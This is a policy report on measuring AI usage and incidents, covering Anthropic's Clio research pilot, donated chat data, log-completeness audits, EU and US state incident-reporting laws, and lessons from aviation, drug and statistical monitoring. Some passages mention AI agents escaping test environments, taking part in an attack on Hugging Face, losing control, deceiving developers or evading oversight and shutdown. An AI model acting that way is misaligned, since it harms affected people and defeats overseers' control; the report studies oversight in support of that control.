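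Each group wrote questions for Clio to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped with the technical wording, and the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each group. Its staff checked every cluster of conversations that Clio described, then passed the descriptions and counts to the groups, which had about 60 days to analyse them.

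The outsiders learned things the company had not set out to measure. The Stanford team, for example, found that people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. An indicator of risky use would need to measure something close to this, although the finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential.

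That dependence caused trouble elsewhere in the pilot. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Testing on WildChat didn't always help, because its conversations include more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic. With a regularly repeated indicator, observers could improve the wording once and then keep it. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and repeating a reviewed question should be cheaper than approving a new one each time.

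The researchers had considerable independence. Their contracts allowed Anthropic to review the research only for user privacy, confidential company information, details that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. They may publish findings that embarrass the company. But Anthropic made the final decision on what data to share, and it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. For Stanford's study, Anthropic reports that the affected groups were 1.9% of the total but contained 4.3% of the conversations, so they were larger than average. Anthropic shared most of what it found about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. It told the researchers why it had changed each group, which seems a sensible minimum for any such programme.

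Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify people from the results. They failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will make rare harms even harder to see. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that the audit settles whether Clio protects privacy. It reports a test on a local copy of Clio, which found that layers of informal protection can still leak information, and calls for formal guarantees.

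A researcher who sends a remote query still has to trust that the company ran the agreed query on the agreed data and returned the real answer. An independent organisation could run the query instead, but it would need access to the company's servers.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers their own conversations without a company's permission. Stein and colleagues cite WildChat as an example of donation with consent. Researchers explain how they will use the chats, users agree to share them, and the researchers remove names and other identifying details before releasing the collection. Anyone can then read the text, test a classifier on it, or disagree with someone else's interpretation, none of which is possible with Clio's output.

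Donors and their conversations differ from typical users and conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, while another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, contained more attempts to test a model's limits. Researchers can correct for some differences. For example, if coding made up 15% of donated chats but 30% of real use, they could give each coding chat more weight.

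Researchers can't correct donated data for the conversations that people withhold. Suppose one in 1,000 users has asked a chatbot for help with a crime, and these users are a tenth as likely as others to donate. Only about one in 10,000 donors would have made such a request, and researchers couldn't tell from the donated data that the true rate was ten times higher. People who were embarrassed or harmed by a conversation might also withhold it.

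With donated chats, outsiders have to trust the donors rather than the company. A donor could delete the worst conversations before sharing the rest, or invent one. Donated chats are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is, but they are good for checking whether an automated classifier recognises it. Donation is also one of the few ways to see how people use open-weight models on their own machines.

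### Checking that the logs are complete

Privacy protections make it harder to learn about the people in the data, but they can't show whether records are missing. Suppose a company had a million agent sessions in a month and supplied 900,000, leaving out those where agents did the most damage. Every group could still exceed the minimum size, the noise could be added correctly, and the privacy specialists could find nothing wrong. The specialists at Imperial College received the descriptions Anthropic planned to publish, and their task was to identify people, not to look for missing conversations.

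Companies declare many of the gaps in their data. Anthropic left all its business and API customers out of the pilot (an API lets other companies' software send requests to a model). For Claude Code, it used only conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Readers who know this can avoid treating the results as representative of all use. Undeclared gaps are worse, but they can be accidental. For example, an engineer might forget to connect a new product to the logging system.

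Outsiders could check whether the logs are complete by comparing them with records kept for other purposes. Business customers pay by the token, so if the invoices for a month covered ten billion tokens and the logs contained eight billion, a fifth of the paid use would be missing. Cloud hosts' records of computing time could provide a similar check. An auditor could also ask a few application builders for their own session totals and compare them with the host's figures. Free chatbots have no invoices, and a survey of users would be too rough to detect a gap of a few per cent.

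Another approach is to create sessions on purpose. An observer could open ordinary accounts, hold conversations at random times, and then ask an auditor to look for them in the full logs. If the company had lost 1% of sessions at random, the probability of noticing would be:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of test sessions. With 300 sessions the probability is about 95%. The observer would need accounts on every product and in every large region, since they couldn't tell from 300 chatbot conversations that a coding agent's logs were missing. The accounts would also have to look ordinary, or the company could take care to keep their records.

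The choice of sample also needs protection, because a company with complete logs could still show outsiders only a flattering part of them. The company could first publish a hash of its numbered list of sessions, so that observers could detect any later change to it. The observer would then choose session numbers at random, and the company would have to run the query on those sessions. This would stop the company from choosing the sample or removing sessions after seeing the question. It wouldn't reveal sessions that were never listed, so observers would still need the test conversations and invoices.

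Internal use is the hardest to check, because outsiders can't open test accounts and there are no invoices. The best method is probably to compare the company's reported internal use with the computing power it used to run its models, minus the amount that served customers. But the company usually keeps those records too, so someone would have to inspect them on its premises.

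## What the law already makes developers report

Outsiders who have studied AI companies' usage data have so far needed the companies' permission. Governments can demand information without it, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report some incidents. A separate EU law lets researchers request data from very large online services. Most of the developers' filings cover a single incident or model, so they contain few figures that an observer could compare between companies.

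The table shows the main duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and remedies | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a code of practice | Nothing routine |
| California's SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual report from 2027 |
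| California's SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers, to the same office | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing routine |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a new state office | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Annual reports, as the governor announced |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, to approved researchers | Data for one study | Set in each request | The researchers' findings |

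### The EU's incident reports and information requests

The AI Act's strictest reporting duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It does not specify how many days they have to do so.

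A voluntary code of practice fills that gap. Providers can use it to show that they comply, and most relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. As published in July 2025, the code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

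The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the cause and the remedy. They should also mention related patterns, such as data on near misses. This is the closest the code comes to an indicator, but each company decides which near misses are related and how to count them. Under the code, companies should also monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting user feedback. Because they largely choose their own measures, two companies could both comply while counting entirely different things.

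Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. If it sends a formal request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information sought and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

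The European Commission sent the first requests within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covers safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covers copyright. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

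Reports differ on the requests' date and legal force. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler also says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system but risk a fine if their answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines for failing to answer, so a provider would have been unwise to treat the request as optional.

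This power is probably more useful for indicators than the duty to report incidents, because the AI Office can ask every provider the same question. For instance, it could ask how many agent sessions each provider had last quarter and how many ended in a serious incident, as long as the AI Office needed the answers to check compliance. The answers would go to the Commission, so the public would see comparable figures only if the Commission could release them without exposing trade secrets.

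### California and New York's four-line form

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says only large developers must report incidents. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says every frontier developer must, which fits the bill text published by Sidley, another law firm. Members of the public can also report incidents.

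The form is very short. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The last item is valuable because outsiders have so few other ways to learn about internal deployment. None of the four concerns exposure.

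Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These could reveal a great deal about how companies use their own models, but the summaries are confidential, and each company writes its own assessment. One company might discuss sabotage by research agents and another the theft of its model, so the summaries could not be combined to show a trend.

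The state doesn't have to release incident reports under its public-records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must write an annual report with anonymised and combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't specify which statistics to include, so the office could write a few general paragraphs or publish the same table every year. It would be much better to settle on the table before the first edition, since a later change would make the figures harder to compare across years.

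New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for an incident report. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California.

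New York also creates a permanent office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the disclosures, and the office can write further rules. Large developers will share the cost, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York has therefore decided who will pay, unlike the governments that endorsed the ocean list.

### One incident under three laws

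The attack on Hugging Face shows how differently the rules can treat the same event. Suppose it happened again in July 2027, with all three laws in force, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role on day 0.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it qualify? | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear | Unclear |
| First report due | Day 5, under the code | Day 15 | Day 3 |
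| Who receives it | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Events, harm, cause and remedy, with later updates | The four items | The same four items |

In 2026, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the real attack under the AI Act. It is less clear whether the two states' laws cover the attack, because they define a critical safety incident more narrowly. One category is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the attack is not known to have hurt anyone. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

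The remaining category is deception, which, in the New York wording that IRMI gives, requires a model to use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test environment has defeated a control, but it may not have deceived anyone. The law also excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. If the test was meant to measure hacking, that exclusion might not cover deception, but OpenAI's lawyers and the state could easily disagree about that.

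If the attack had disabled a hospital's computers and injured a patient, OpenAI should file a first report with each of the three authorities, all within 12 days. Anyone who added up the authorities' totals would count the event three times, unless the reports shared a reference number.

The deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Even a 72-hour rule would allow a delay as long as the 84 days in the Medicare case if the company didn't notice the problem for the first 81.

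### A federal bill without a vote

The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bill called the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Trahan helped draft the wider package behind the bill, and her office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

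The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite it, possibly without him. The new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. By then her party will control the committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

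Under a rival bill from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, reports would go to the Department of Commerce within seven days. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, they would include attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. The bill would therefore cover many near misses that the state laws leave out.

### How researchers can request data in the EU

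Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, outsiders choose the question. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as "very large".

A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually in the country where the service has its EU base. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to protect the data. The project must help people understand risks to society in the EU or assess how the company addresses them. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a request with a deadline. The company has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to change the request.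 The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

A simpler route covers publicly visible data, such as posts, and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations without the full vetting. Companies have resisted providing even this access. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data, and had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok two months earlier.

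The route to internal data opened only in October 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, take readers away from news sites. That study already concerns generative AI, but it reaches Google's AI through the company's search engine.

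ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because ChatGPT can search the web as well as answer from the model alone (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

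It is unclear whether researchers can get data about ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it does. The answer matters a great deal for monitoring, since someone who asks for advice about suicide may never trigger a web search. The simpler route won't help much either, because ChatGPT conversations, unlike posts on X, are normally private.

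If chat does count, researchers could use Article 40 to calculate a rate with a known denominator, which the incident forms don't provide. They could request the number of conversations about self-harm in each month, the number that OpenAI's safety systems flagged, and the total number. But each approval covers one project, and another team might define self-harm differently. To turn the project into an indicator, somebody would have to apply for the same data repeatedly, and regulators would have to approve each application.

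### Which indicators the filings could supply

The Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching, and it doesn't show how often anyone searched. Companies also report their users in different ways. Reddit, for example, gave an upper limit of 57.2 million rather than an estimate.

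The incident reports could support a few more indicators, including one of the five candidates scored earlier, the time from incident to report.

| Indicator | Could an authority calculate it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents per year | Yes | Narrow definition and few cases |
| Share associated with internal use | Yes, from the fourth item on the form | Companies may disagree about "associated" |
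| Time from incident to report | Yes, from the date on the form and the date it arrived | Covers only reported incidents |
| Serious incidents per million agent sessions | No | The form doesn't ask for sessions |
| Agent hours by sector | No | The form doesn't ask for hours |
| Share of actions taken without human approval | No | The form covers incidents, not normal use |

Small numbers will make even the first three hard to interpret. If California received a steady average of four reports a year, it would still receive seven or more in about one year in nine. A rise from four to seven would look alarming in an annual report but could easily be chance. Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies, because readers could probably guess which company was behind an incident that had been in the news.

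A count of zero would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that there were no serious incidents, that companies had missed some, or that their lawyers had decided that what happened fell outside the definition. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. Even if that is true, the state's incident law might not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents, because they may not have injured anyone or involved deception.

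Authorities could obtain the missing denominator without lengthening the incident form. Each developer could file a separate quarterly return with its total agent sessions and internal agent hours, even if it had no incidents. New York's new office might be able to require this through its rulemaking power, although a developer could argue that only the legislature can add a duty. The EU's AI Office could start sooner by asking for these totals in its next round of requests.

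### Burden, secrecy and the right threshold

The patchwork of state laws that companies and many Republicans object to looks manageable for incident reports. California and New York ask for the same four items, and a company that has lost control of an agent will spend far more time investigating than filling in the form. Different definitions of an incident would cost companies more than duplicate forms, because lawyers would have to analyse every incident several times. They would also make statistics hard to compare across states, so both companies and observers would benefit from a common definition.

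There is more reason to keep the reports secret than the totals. A description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack before the company has fixed the weakness, and a company that expects bad publicity may interpret the definition as narrowly as it can. But neither argument justifies hiding how many incidents there were, when they happened and how long companies took to report them. The NRC likewise publishes less detail about nuclear plants' security than about their safety.

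Deciding how much companies should have to report is harder. With a high threshold, like the one in the two states, officials mostly hear about disasters and not the near misses that might have warned them. A low threshold could overwhelm a small office with trivial cases. Moran's bill would have the Department of Commerce set the exact thresholds after consulting developers and outside experts.

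Short deadlines add to the problem, since a company may not know after 72 hours whether an agent deceived its monitors or just made a mistake. Under both the EU's code and Moran's bill, a company can file an incomplete first report and is asked for more later. Officials would have to revise their counts when an incident turned out to be of a different kind.

Two thresholds would probably work best. Companies would report each serious incident individually and quickly, and include near misses only as totals in the quarterly return, alongside the number of sessions. A company that monitored more of its sessions would report more near misses, so each company should also state what share it monitored.

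## Public agencies, trusted intermediaries and observatories as collectors

A regulator may not be the best body to collect quarterly returns of agent sessions and incidents, because companies that fear a fine may look less hard for incidents. Three other kinds of body could collect them instead. A statistical office can compel companies to supply data but keeps each company's figures secret. A trusted intermediary handles confidential data from competing companies and publishes only combined results. An observatory has no legal powers and relies on whatever data it can find or persuade people to share.

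### A statistical office that can demand data

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces the country's inflation and employment figures. Stein and colleagues suggest its legal powers as a model for collecting AI data. They also note that payment companies already give the ONS aggregate figures, and a similar arrangement for AI could be a gentler way to begin.

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets the UK Statistics Authority, which runs the ONS, send a business a written notice demanding information the business holds. Small businesses are exempt. A notice can specify the form of the data and require deliveries on several dates, which suits a recurring indicator. It can also require the company to consult the Authority before changing how it collects or stores the information. For AI, this would give the Authority some warning of a break in the series, for example if a developer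 planned to change what it logs as a session.

A company that complies does not breach any duty of confidence, so a developer could not refuse because of its contracts with business customers. It could refuse if disclosure might harm national security or would break data protection law. The power covers only information the company already holds. If a developer keeps no record of what its agents did for a customer, a notice can't require it to start counting incidents. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by a fine, as is knowingly or recklessly supplying false information. Directors who agreed to the offence are also liable.

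The law separates the ONS from enforcement mainly through secrecy. Under a 2007 act, staff who disclose information that identifies a person or company can go to prison for up to two years. There are exceptions, including for court orders and criminal investigations. Under the 2017 act, the Authority may use what it obtains only for its own functions. A regulator therefore couldn't simply ask the ONS for one developer's incident rate to fine that developer.

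Other rules limit political control. The Authority answers to Parliament rather than to a minister, and ministers have not seen ONS figures before publication since 2017. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the Authority's statement of how it would use the new powers. Those powers are weaker against government departments than against companies. If a department refuses a request, the Authority can only put the correspondence before Parliament. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so public embarrassment would be the only sanction if it withheld its own incident records.

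Taxpayers fund the ONS, so it does not depend on the companies it measures for money, but its budget can still be cut. A good legal position also does not guarantee good data. In October 2023 the ONS suspended its main employment estimates because too few households were answering the survey behind them. That survey is voluntary, so compulsory notices to a handful of AI companies would avoid the same problem. The more likely failure is that statisticians would define an agent session and products would then change until the definition no longer fit. A notice would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer without staff or assets in the UK.

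Totals are also harder to publish when there are only a few companies, because statistical offices normally withhold a total that would let one company work out another's figure. Under a common rule, an office withholds any total that lets a competitor estimate a company's figure to within a set margin. Suppose that in one quarter company A had 500 million agent sessions, B had 300 million and C had 50 million. If the ONS published the total of 850 million, B could subtract its own sessions and learn that A had at most 550 million, which is only 10% above the true figure. With a 15% margin, the office would withhold this total, although it might still publish a rate without the totals behind it.

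### Airlines' data in MITRE's hands

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the airlines began to pool safety data voluntarily through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). According to an FAA report to Congress (2020), the airlines would not send sensitive data until they had agreed how to protect it. They chose MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, to hold the data.

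An airline sends recordings from its aircraft and safety reports from its crews to MITRE. MITRE removes details that would identify a flight, such as the aircraft's tail number, and combines the rest with radar tracks, weather data and reports from air traffic controllers. Each airline can then compare its own record with an anonymous average. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which problems deserve a full study, and a joint safety team uses the results to recommend changes.

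The FAA pays for the programme. The business aviation trade association NBAA (2017) says MITRE's position reassures operators who worry about privacy. A federal audit, the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), describes MITRE's duties as keeping the data confidential, calculating the combined results and using the data only as the board directs. Nobody may use the data to punish an airline.

Seven airlines signed agreements in 2007, according to ASIAS, although MITRE says that four initially agreed to share data. MITRE has since put the number at 46, covering more than 99% of American airline operations. By 2020 the programme had access to over 31 million flight records. An AI version could cover most use of frontier models by signing up only a few companies. But with so few companies, the average would be less anonymous, because each could make a good guess at whose data was behind it.

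The programme has influenced specific decisions. Planes approaching two parallel runways at Denver had been triggering collision-avoidance alarms. In 2022, after analysis by ASIAS, the airport adopted a three-degree offset approach to one runway, which keeps the planes further apart. ASIAS describes this as the end of a ten-year effort, so even a well-supplied intermediary can be slow to produce a change.

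### What the airline programme missed

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the official investigation, found that several datasets had contained signs of the danger for years.

| What the records counted near the airport | Average frequency |
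|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between planes and helicopters, found in an ASIAS review | About 18 a year |
| Helicopters on two routes that came within 500 feet of a plane | 5.6 a month |
| Collision-avoidance alarms in planes | About 15 a month |
| Planes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

These figures cover different periods and kinds of event. Many of the 390 encounters were probably routine, because pilots who can see each other may safely fly less than a mile apart. But even the 500-foot measure gives about 67 events a year, nearly four times the number of pilots' reports in the ASIAS review. Other reporting systems held more reports, some perhaps about the same events.

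ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the airport. It could not detect the same pattern closer in, because the alarms it relied on are switched off when a descending plane is below 900 feet. The programme had access to radar-based distances but did not actively monitor them. The Army did not take part in the programme, and the airline involved, which did, waited three to six months for its data to appear on the dashboards.

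The FAA had also missed warning signs in its own data. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none as a near collision. The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events, which would let people outside the programme look for patterns.

An AI intermediary could fail in similar ways. If only developers belonged to it, the companies that run agents in their own products might never learn that other companies had the same problem. The NTSB describes a helicopter operator that changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners. Hosts and application builders should therefore also be members, and someone should be required to examine the pooled data at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the board to request a study.

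### Reports that go to NASA

ASIAS depends mainly on agreements with companies, while America's older Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on individuals. The older system began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

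The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. A year later NASA, the US space agency, began to run the reporting system as a neutral third party, with the FAA paying. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report anything that seems unsafe. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the system protects them:

1. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and may telephone the reporter with questions.
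2. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a date stamp, and erases its own copy. Afterwards only the reporter can prove who sent the report.
3. Staff remove other identifying details, put selected reports into a public database and destroy the originals.
4. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, the reporter can produce the strip and escape a fine or suspension.

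The protection in the last step applies only if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had a clean record for the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA says the system has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts from 8,846 reports, or about one for every 250. One alert in 2023 concerned two aviation charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA can't order such corrections, but the FAA committed to correcting the charts.

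The system also can't measure how often events happen. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, mostly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. Funding is another possible weakness, since NASA depends on another agency to pay for the system. In 2025 some pilots feared cuts, although Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* an assurance that the government was only carrying out a routine review.

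An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system would probably collect information that logs don't contain, such as an engineer's worry that colleagues had stopped reading an agent's work before approving it. But it would need to protect people differently. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. AI engineers need no licence and are more likely to fear that their employer will dismiss or sue them for revealing secrets, so a regulator's promise of leniency would do little for them without legal protection against the employer. Even in aviation, the NTSB found that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, despite having a confidential reporting system of their own.

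### Questions that travel to the records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors medicines through an intermediary that avoids collecting most of the data. Congress told the agency in 2007 to build a monitoring system that used existing health records, and the result, Sentinel, went into full operation in 2016 after a pilot. Insurers and health-care organisations that together cover more than 100 million people keep their records on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it and normally returns only counts.

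The blood thinner dabigatran shows why it is useful to count users as well as incidents. After the drug's approval in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for the older drug warfarin. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding because the drug was new. The Sentinel pilot could count the patients who took each drug as well as those who bled, and it found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. In November 2012 the FDA announced that it would not change its advice to doctors. AI incident counts usually lack this kind of denominator.

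The first analysis did not fully allow for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014, a larger FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran, but fewer strokes and deaths. Insurance records are kept for billing, so they leave out many things researchers want to know. The FDA pays for the system and can publish the combined results, but the partners join by contract and could leave.

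Like Sentinel, Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers sent questions to where the data was held. Unlike the pilot, Sentinel has many partners that answer the same question in the same format, and those partners did not make the drug. An insurer loses nothing if dabigatran turns out to be dangerous, whereas an AI developer would be running the program on its own product. The closest equivalent to an insurer would be a large customer, such as a bank or hospital, that uses agents from several developers. A network of such customers would not cover use by ordinary consumers, but it could compare developers without relying on any of them. Getting customers to keep their logs in a common format would probably be the hardest part.

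### An observatory without legal powers

All of these systems are national, while AI companies sell their products across the world. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, propose an international body with six functions:

- a standard database of AI incidents
- a register of the AI systems with the greatest social and economic effects
- shared data on spending, uses and where AI activity takes place
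- working groups on subjects such as jobs, education and health care
- model laws and policy options for governments
- an annual report, with predictions for the next two to three years

The register is the part of the proposal most relevant to incident rates. Observers would choose systems by the number of people affected, the stakes, and the hours people spend interacting with them. Those hours could serve as a rough measure of exposure. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version of the proposal by the same group, leaves out the shared data and the policy options.

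The model for the proposed observatory is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to give governments scientific information. Like the IPCC, the observatory would have governments among its members, choose its experts from members' nominations and leave decisions to governments. It would have to work much faster than the IPCC, and it might reward whistleblowers.

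The comparison with the IPCC is convincing for the annual report but less so for the database and the register. The IPCC assesses research published by others, and the measurements behind that research come from weather stations and satellites in networks such as those of the Global Climate Observing System. Much of the equivalent network for AI deployment is missing. Mulgan and colleagues recognise that much about AI is secret, but they rely mainly on persuasion to get companies to take part. They also don't say who would pay.

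They warned that the greatest risk was a series of unconnected efforts, and that is roughly what followed. The OECD runs an incident monitor, and a group of international experts produces the *International AI Safety Report*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel is meant to summarise existing research in an annual report without prescribing policy. This is close to the annual report that was proposed, but the panel can't compel a company to hand over usage logs.

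Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, shows how much an observer can do without governments or legal powers. It estimates the computing power behind AI models from papers and company announcements, and tracks the construction of large data centres using satellite images and building permits. It publishes its data and methods so others can check its estimates. It can also work much faster than a body that needs many governments to agree.

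Public evidence can stop being available, however, as Costa found for the training compute of closed models. Satellite images can show that a data centre has grown, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. They also can't show incidents such as an agent deleting someone's files.

Funding can also create doubts about a collector's independence. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, the month after it launched the test, and later accepted that it should have been more open. This doesn't show that the test was biased, but Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that if governments did not measure AI, companies would fund others to do it in ways that suited their commercial interests. They wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core data, and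 outside groups to do some of the work.

### The same incident rate in different hands

The table compares the designs. For observatories, it combines the proposed global body with Epoch's way of working.

| Design | Path of the data | Power to obtain it | Right to publish | Money | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Company to government statisticians | Legal notice | Totals that identify no company | Taxpayers | Outdated definitions and foreign companies |
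| ASIAS | Company to MITRE, then back to members | None | Decided by a joint board | The regulator | Members overlook evidence they already have |
| NASA's system | Individual to NASA, then to the public and authorities | None, but reporters gain protection | Anonymous accounts and alerts | The regulator | Too few people report, or nobody acts |
| Sentinel | Question to partners, counts back | Contracts | Combined results | The regulator | Records leave out the harm |
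| Observatory | Public sources and volunteers to researchers | None | Everything it finds | Donors or member governments | Companies publish less |

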